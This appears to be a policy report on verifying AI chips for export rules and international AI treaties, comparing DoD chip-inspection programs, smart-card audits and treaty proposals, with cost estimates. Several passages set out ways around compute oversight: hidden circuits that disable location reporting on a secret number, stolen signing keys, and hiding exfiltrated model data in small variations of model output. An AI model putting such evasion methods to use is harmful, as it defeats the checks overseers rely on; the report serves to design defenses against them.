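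Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, already has a tool of this kind. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no starting date. Voltgrid News reports that the signed statements the tool relies on work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, so a rule that depended on them would not cover many chips already in use.

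Researchers have proposed more demanding features. A 2024 RAND report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes chips that stop working unless their license is renewed, and chips that can communicate at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. Owners would have a strong reason to defeat either feature. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published the same year by the Center for a New American Security, found that leading AI chips already had much of the necessary functionality, but that its security needed to improve.

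*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (James Petrie and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by proposing a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, with an open design that outsiders can audit. This could make inspection much easier. The guarantee processor could be small and made in an older factory, so inspectors could image all of it at a reasonable cost. They would still have to show that the AI chip cannot bypass it.

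### A different adversary and a different product

DoD mainly feared that a foreign government would add something to a chip whose designer wanted it clean. A national AI-chip rule has to deal first with owners, who may tamper with the chip after buying it, and designers, who may put little effort into a feature that customers dislike. A designer can weaken the feature without the factory's help, and the chip will still match its layout file. The regulator therefore has to review the design before comparing the chip with the file.

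The products also differ. DoD buys many designs in small lots, sometimes a few hundred chips of one type. AI-chip companies sell a small number of designs in very large quantities, so one careful examination can inform decisions about far more chips.

TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, at nodes much more advanced than DMEA's 12 nm limit. Extending DoD's clearance-based model to TSMC would mean rewriting the model's rules on ownership and staff, and would probably bring little benefit because TSMC's factories are so highly automated.

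### What inspecting AI chips might cost

The yearly cost of checking chips can be divided into two parts:

Cost = (designs × revisions × samples × cost per examination) + (units × cost of an electronic check per unit)

Each revision counts separately because changing the circuit requires new masks. The table gives one set of inputs, most of them assumptions because no public source gives the price of comparing a modern AI chip with its layout.

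| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Designs per year | 10 | Assumption |
| Revisions per design | 3 | Assumption |
| Samples per revision | 3 | Assumption |
| Imaging time per sample | 30,000 hours | Scaled from the 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues examined (36 hours for 0.962 mm²) to an assumed 800 mm² |
| Price of microscope time | $100 an hour | Assumption |
| Units sold per year | 10 million | Assumption |
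| Electronic check per unit | $0.25 | Lowest price of existing security devices, according to AFCEA; assumes no installation or labor |

At these values, one examination costs $3 million, so the 90 examinations cost $270 million a year. The electronic checks cost $2.5 million. Examinations make up 99 percent of the total, which comes to about $27 per chip sold. Using SHIELD's one-cent tag instead would barely change the result. Electronic checks would cost more than examinations only if they cost more than $27 per chip, which could happen if a person had to visit and scan each chip.

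The cost per examination is the least certain input. The 28 nm test covered only the bottom layer, and an AI chip has much smaller features. If a full examination cost ten times as much, the total would be about $2.7 billion, or $270 per chip. Assuming a chip sells for $30,000, that is still less than 1 percent of its price. Equipment could be a tighter constraint than money, because completing even one 30,000-hour examination in a month would require about 40 microscopes running around the clock.

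For a small military order of 300 chips, the same three examinations, at $3 million each, would add $30,000 to the price of each chip. Large volumes therefore remove much of the cost problem that DoD faced, as long as the regulator can rely on a few samples.

Even with a perfect method, putting a 1 percent limit on the share of altered chips would require examining 300 complete chips per revision. At $3 million per chip, this would cost $27 billion a year.

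Inspectors could instead examine only the part of the chip that holds the governance feature. If that part takes up 1 mm², imaging it would cost about $3,700 per sample. Inspecting 300 samples of each of the 30 revisions would cost about $33 million, not counting preparation. Destroying 9,000 finished chips would cost $270 million, so the regulator would do better to collect bare chips before packaging. This approach could show that the feature is present and unchanged across many batches, but it would miss a circuit elsewhere on the chip that bypasses the feature.

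The Congressional Budget Office expects the government to spend $12 million carrying out the bill through 2031, which would pay for four full examinations at the lower price. That is enough for Commerce to check records, but not to run an inspection program of this kind.

### Which of DoD's methods would carry over

DoD's most useful method for AI chips is to examine each design once, in depth. The designer would deposit the layout file before production, and an independent laboratory would compare it with a few chips the regulator picked. The laboratory would also need design documents to judge whether the feature works and whether anything can bypass it. DARPA's IRIS program had to work without such documents, but a regulator could require them as a condition of sale.

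The main technical weakness is the detection rate. Puschner and colleagues missed three of ten changes at 28 nm, and nobody has published a comparable test on a leading AI chip. Before relying on a laboratory's findings, the regulator should test the laboratory with chips or files that contain hidden changes and record how many it finds, as DARPA planned to do in TRUST. The regulator should also focus the search on the circuits that store keys, check firmware signatures and connect the governance feature to the rest of the chip.

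Factory data could then help extend the result from the examined chips to the others. If TSMC makes millions of chips of one design, reviewers can compare many batches, and an unusual batch could trigger another examination. Comparison helps much less if every batch has the same fault, because none will stand out. High-volume products may need several sets of masks, so the regulator should sample chips made with each set.

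The June text gives Commerce only limited power to demand such data. According to Huizenga, Commerce could require anyone involved in designing or manufacturing an exported chip to supply information for a record of chips, their locations and their users. This information could include essential details of the security mechanism, but probably not thousands of process measurements. A designer could instead require the data in its contract with the foundry, though it might face the same data-sharing restrictions that hampered RAMP.

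The law's proposed research agenda is close to DoD's recent work. It includes tracing materials and data through a product's life and building databases of existing "trust and assurance data practices". Commerce could save time by starting with DoD's threat catalog and the lessons from RAMP instead of writing its own list.

The use of accredited laboratories would also carry over to a national rule, but the rule would require more of them, since DoD's own center was already short of resources. Private laboratories could do much of the work if the regulator tested their accuracy and assigned them to designers. Letting designers choose their own laboratory would reward laboratories for finding fewer problems.

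Tags are less necessary because recent AI chips already have their own keys. The step that needs protection is when the maker installs or records the key. This often happens during testing, which Coleman's panel rated as a high-risk stage. An employee who copies keys at that step could let smugglers impersonate genuine chips, and no examination of the circuit would reveal the copying.

Firmware needs ongoing review. The June text describes location checks that use "software- or firmware-enabled mechanisms", so an update could weaken the feature on every chip after the laboratory has finished its work. A regulator would have to review the code, confirm that the released file was built from it, and check that chips refuse unsigned or outdated versions. DoD's chip-inspection programs offer little guidance on doing this for a product that is updated often.

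### How smart-card makers open their factories

Smart cards provide a civilian example of factory audits that cross borders. Banks and governments often require the chips in payment cards and passports to pass an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products. The chipmaker pays a licensed laboratory, and a national body, such as Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

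For these chips, the laboratory studies design documents, attacks samples, and visits the design, manufacturing, testing and packaging sites. At each site, auditors check physical security, staff procedures, and the handling of masks, wafers, scrap and secret data. A site can also get its own certificate, which evaluators of other products can reuse until it is due for renewal. A foundry with many customers therefore does not need a full audit for every chip.

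The auditors work in other countries, including at commercial factories in Asia, without requiring everyone who works there to hold a DoD-style security clearance. Chipmakers accept the visits because they cannot sell to many banks and governments otherwise. About 30 countries recognize each other's certificates. The worldwide agreement generally covers only lower levels of evaluation, but European countries have recognized smart-card certificates at much higher levels. A government that wanted to audit TSMC could build on this practice, starting with the sites that handle keys.

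Like DMEA accreditation, the audits do not prove that a finished chip matches its layout. Common Criteria adds laboratory attacks on real samples, but those can miss serious flaws. In 2017, researchers found that a software library in certified Infineon chips produced weak encryption keys, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. The flaw was a design error, and a deliberate weakness could be harder to find. Smart-card chips are also far smaller and simpler than AI processors.

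### How much difference legal power makes

Verifying AI chips may be easier than DoD's record suggests. DoD had many of its difficulties because it was a small customer and could not insist on seeing data, such as the licensed modules missing from the GPS chip's design files. If Commerce required access before a chip could be exported, the owners of such modules would lose sales by refusing.

Recent events support this argument. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests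 for comment. But the company then announced its requirement for foreign neoclouds days before a Senate hearing on its export compliance. The prospect of a law seems to have influenced Nvidia in a way that a small buyer could not.

A regulator can use legal power to get documents, samples, site visits and a working feature, but that power does not improve a microscope's detection rate or make a 3 nm chip simpler.

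The power to bar sales is also hard to use. Suppose a laboratory finds an unexplained circuit in a leading AI chip after the factory has made a million of them. Blocking exports could cost the designer billions of dollars over a circuit that may be a harmless test port. Commerce would face great pressure to approve the chip, and the June text lets it waive requirements that unduly burden US competitiveness if other conditions are met. A rule would be easier to enforce if it required the examination before mass production and allowed smaller penalties, such as a limit on shipments until the designer explains the circuit.

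The requirements in the June text would also not apply to chips inside the United States. That makes sense for a law against smuggling, but a rule meant to monitor how companies train AI systems would have to cover domestic data centers too.

For location checks alone, the regulator may not need to take chips apart at first, because the designer faces penalties for breaking export law, most of the tampering would happen after sale, and every chip can be tested electronically. Spending first on key security, firmware review and the unannounced site inspections Rehman suggests would address the likelier attacks. Physical examination is easier to justify for features that limit or report what a chip does, because a designer or a large customer could gain a great deal from a hidden way around them.

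## What the record implies for a treaty between rival states

A national regulator can order a chip designer to hand over its files, but a treaty inspector would depend on the cooperation of a government that may itself be trying to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a state could coordinate its chip designers, factories, cloud companies and users against the inspectors. Most hardware security research treats only the companies that make, assemble or test a chip as untrusted. Several of the security experts interviewed for the paper said its scenario differed from the threats they usually study.

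### Who trusts whom

In the table below, the host is the state whose chips are under inspection.

| | DoD's programs | National rule | Treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | DoD and its contractors | A regulator | The rival state, or a joint body |
| Designer | Usually wants a clean chip | Must obey the law but may cut corners | May be acting for the host |
| Factory | Cleared, or distrusted | Commercial, with little reason to cheat | May be acting for the host |
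| Owner of the chips | DoD | Companies that face penalties | The host, or companies it controls |
| Access to the design | Owned or demanded by contract, except for off-the-shelf parts | A condition of sale | Whatever the treaty allows |
| Main fear | An added circuit | A weakened or bypassed feature | A hidden way to disable the feature |

The last column depends on who designed and made the chips. If US inspectors visited a Chinese data center full of Nvidia chips, they could get the design from Nvidia and would mainly worry about what the owner had done to the chips. If the chips came from Huawei, the inspectors would have to suspect the designer too. Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with Nvidia chips in Texas. China would not see TSMC as a neutral manufacturer, because China claims Taiwan and the United States arms the island.

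The host has its own fears, because a feature that reports on a chip could also be used to spy on its user, and one that can limit the chip could be used to shut it down in a crisis. Both sides therefore have a reason to want the chip inspected, but they would be looking for different things.

### What a clearance is worth to a rival

A government grants a security clearance when it judges that a person will be loyal to it. That judgment gives a rival no evidence that a chip made by cleared staff is clean. It may even give the rival a reason for suspicion, since a government would choose cleared staff to carry out a secret order.

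Baker and colleagues mention the Trusted Foundry program as a possible source of chips that the inspecting state can trust. These chips would suit equipment that US inspectors bring with them, such as a processor that analyzes data from a data center. DMEA's 12 nm limit would matter less for them than for an AI processor. But the host state would worry that the factory had built in a way to spy. If each side supplied its own device and both devices ran the same calculation, a difference between the results would expose tampering with either one.

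DoD's practice of placing independent assessors alongside the supplier carries over better to a treaty, because neither side has to trust the other's staff. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades, accompanied by representatives of the host state.

### Who holds the reference layout

DARPA's TRUST program assumed that at some point in a chip's production, DoD had a version of the design it could trust. According to *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*, this could be anything from the original specification to the layout file. Rival states verifying each other's chips under a treaty would start without such a version.

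The designer could at least commit to one layout file before production by giving the inspectors a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The designer could not then substitute a new file to match an altered chip. However, if the original file contains a backdoor, the chip will still match the file.

Inspectors would therefore also have to check that the layout implements the claimed netlist, with no extra analog parts, and that the netlist itself has no backdoor. They could extract a netlist from the layout, or rerun the designer's software and compare the results. Baker and colleagues warn that rerunning the software may not give the same result each time, and that doing so for a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. They list matching a scanned layout to the original design code as an open research problem.

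All this assumes that the host discloses the relevant files. If it refuses, the inspectors will have to work without them, as DARPA's IRIS contractors did, but on a far more complex chip.

### Who controls the keys

SHIELD's server kept a copy of every dielet's secret key. Under a treaty, neither state could be trusted with such copies. The host could use them to impersonate chips it has moved, and the inspecting state could use them to fake evidence of a violation.

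A better arrangement is for each chip to generate its own secret key and give both sides only the matching public key, which lets them check the chip's answers but not forge them. Inspectors would still have to examine the circuit that generates the keys, because its designer could rig it and then predict the keys.

Designers also normally hold the key that signs firmware updates, and Baker and colleagues think a treaty would need a way to revoke that key. The treaty could also require both states to sign each update, but then either could block an urgent security fix.

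Even a well-managed key can be stolen if the chip that stores it is not secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies theft of this key as the main security problem for remote location checks. A later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives firmware-based tracking only a supplementary role, because current AI chips would probably not withstand a nation-state's attack.

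Physical seals avoid the problem of secret keys. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on nuclear material as the main precedent for detailed hardware inspections. The agency checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). An intact seal on a server suggests that nobody has opened it since the last visit, but inspectors can't use the seal to verify the chips that were already inside when they applied it.

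### Whether the host could forge factory data

Process data would lose most of its value, because a hostile government could order the designer, the factory and the software vendors to supply false records that agree with one another.

Inspectors could make forgery riskier by collecting the records for every wafer before choosing which wafers to measure themselves. If 1 percent of the records were false, measuring 230 randomly chosen wafers would give them a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false record. But this only works for properties they can measure on a wafer, such as the width of a wire. It would not reveal a backdoor in the design, because the factory could build the backdoor into the chips and still report accurate measurements for every wafer.

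Baker suggests that inspectors could install their own instruments on chipmaking machines and monitor everything that enters or leaves the factory. These measures would help reveal chips the host made in secret, but would not show what is in a chip's circuit.

### Whether good conduct can establish trust

For Wilt and colleagues, a supplier's past performance is no substitute for checking each design, using data that only trusted parties know and measure.

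Past performance is even weaker evidence under a treaty, because a state could make untampered chips for years and then tamper with the generation it needs for a secret project. AI chips also change so quickly that a good record soon applies mostly to old designs.

However, an inspection method can earn a track record even if the inspected state cannot. Baker reviewed agreements on nuclear nonproliferation, US and Russian weapons limits, and nuclear tests, and found no known major failure of the strongest widely used inspection system for each type of agreement. This is the best historical evidence for optimism, but it rests on at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If there were three and the systems caught them all, then by TRUST's formula we could be 90 percent confident only that the systems catch at least 56 percent of such attempts. Earlier nonproliferation inspections,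 which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon. A few hundred transistors on a chip are also much harder to find than a reactor.

Wilt and colleagues' argument also gives a reason for optimism. If adversaries hold back when they fear exposure, an imperfect inspection can still deter tampering, as long as the host does not know which changes the inspectors would miss.

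Rival states could not meet the US programs' requirement that only trusted parties measure the data, because no party has the trust of both sides. If the inspectors worked alone, the host could accuse them of stealing secrets or inventing a violation. The two states would instead need a measurement that each can verify for itself.

### What a joint inspection would need

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could review chip designs for backdoors and check a few randomly chosen chips, under strict rules against leaks. A procedure for such a group might look like this:

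1. Before production, the designer gives both sides hashes of the design code, netlist, layout file and firmware.
2. The two sides choose the sample together. Each picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it, mixed with random text so that the other side can't guess it. They then reveal the numbers and add them. For a batch of 10,000 chips, 7,312 and 5,904 add up to 13,216, and dropping the first digit selects chip 3,216. Neither side can steer the result.
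3. Both sides seal the chips and accompany them to the laboratory.
4. The inspecting state brings two identical microscopes. The host picks one to take apart and search for hidden transmitters, and the group uses the other.
5. Each side analyzes the images with its own software, on computers with no outside connection. Only the agreed results leave the building.
6. Some of the reference files contain changes that the analysts don't know about, so that both sides can see how many the laboratory finds.
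7. The designer has a fixed time to explain any remaining differences, and the treaty says what happens if the explanation fails.

The group would also have to examine some firmware physically. A chip can measure its firmware at startup and report the result, but malicious firmware could report a false measurement. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest imaging the memory that holds the first code the chip runs, which manufacturers often make permanent. For the rest of the firmware, the two sides could simulate a correct startup together and use the result as their reference.

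Speed is another problem, because an advanced chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues propose stripping many copies of a chip, each to a different layer, and imaging them in parallel. This would be much faster, but it assumes the copies are identical. If the host altered only some of the chips, the combined picture could miss parts of the change.

### Finding the feature and ruling out a bypass

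Even after a chip answers a challenge correctly and images show the required circuit, inspectors have to confirm that the circuit controls what it is supposed to. Baker and colleagues warn that a security circuit with a well-known open design could be a decoy with no working connection to the rest of the chip.

To rule out a hidden way to disable a feature such as location reporting, inspectors have to consider the whole chip, its firmware and the other chips in its package. Suppose a few hundred gates switch off location reporting when the chip receives a certain 128-bit number. Even at a trillion guesses a second, a year of testing would cover only about one in 10¹⁹ of the possible numbers, so inspectors would have to find the gates in the chip's circuitry.

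This is close to the problem that TRUST addressed, but harder without a trusted design to compare with the chip. A designer working for the host could compromise the chip without adding anything to the layout, by leaving a test port open or keeping a firmware key that it claims to have destroyed.

The number of chips inspectors must examine depends on how many the host alters. If every chip has the bypass, one perfect examination is enough. If only 10,000 do, they could be hard to find among the world's advanced AI chips, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts at 20.2 million, citing the research group Epoch AI. By a formula that Baker uses, inspectors would have to examine about 4,650 random chips for a 90 percent chance of including an altered one. At the $3 million per examination assumed earlier, that would cost about $14 billion.

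### Relying less on the AI chip

Proposals for AI treaties more often rely on features of a chip than provide for checking what is inside it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four call for verification functions on the chip, and only two of those four also call for factory inspections. The comparison somewhat understates the attention given to chip contents because it does not count Baker and colleagues' plans for imaging sampled chips.

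Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current or next-generation AI chips are strong enough. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Security has improved elsewhere, for example in the startup protection on iPhones. But a flaw in an AI chip's hardware usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

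They are more optimistic about verification as a whole, because chip features are only one of six largely independent methods in their plan. The others are devices that record data traffic, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, although many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

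DoD's inspection methods would suit devices outside the AI chip better than the chip itself. The two states could develop a simple, open design together, watch the devices being made and take apart a random sample. They could also make inspection easier by choosing an older process node and leaving out cells that look alike under a microscope.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tries to avoid needing any chip that both sides trust. It cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique for verifying a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The threats include malicious bought-in modules, changes to the doping of transistors, and swapping one chip for another inside the package.

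The proposed device would sit on the cables between a data center and the outside world and compute hashes of all the traffic. A passive optical splitter would send the host a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the host could confirm that they got only the correct hashes. The inspectors could later pick some hashes and require the host to produce the original data, which a secure facility would check by rerunning the work. The host could still run a secret job, but would struggle to get the results out unnoticed.

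The design has its own gaps. Inspectors would have to make sure no other connection leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues also estimate that a busy data center could hide tens of megabits of data per second in the small random variations of its AI models' output. At 20 megabits per second, it could send out a one-terabyte model in less than five days.

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a simpler last resort: cutting the power. If inspectors cannot settle their doubts about a known data center, they can demand that the host switch it off, then check that it stays off. This works whatever the chips contain, but the host loses the use of them, so states would probably accept it only in a crisis. It also doesn't address data centers that inspectors have not found.

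Few people have worked on better methods, so it is uncertain how far such methods could narrow these gaps. Baker and colleagues found that most of the research problems they list were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. Research on one leading idea, secure devices attached to AI chips, received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, less than a tenth of the value of DARPA's four main TRUST contracts.
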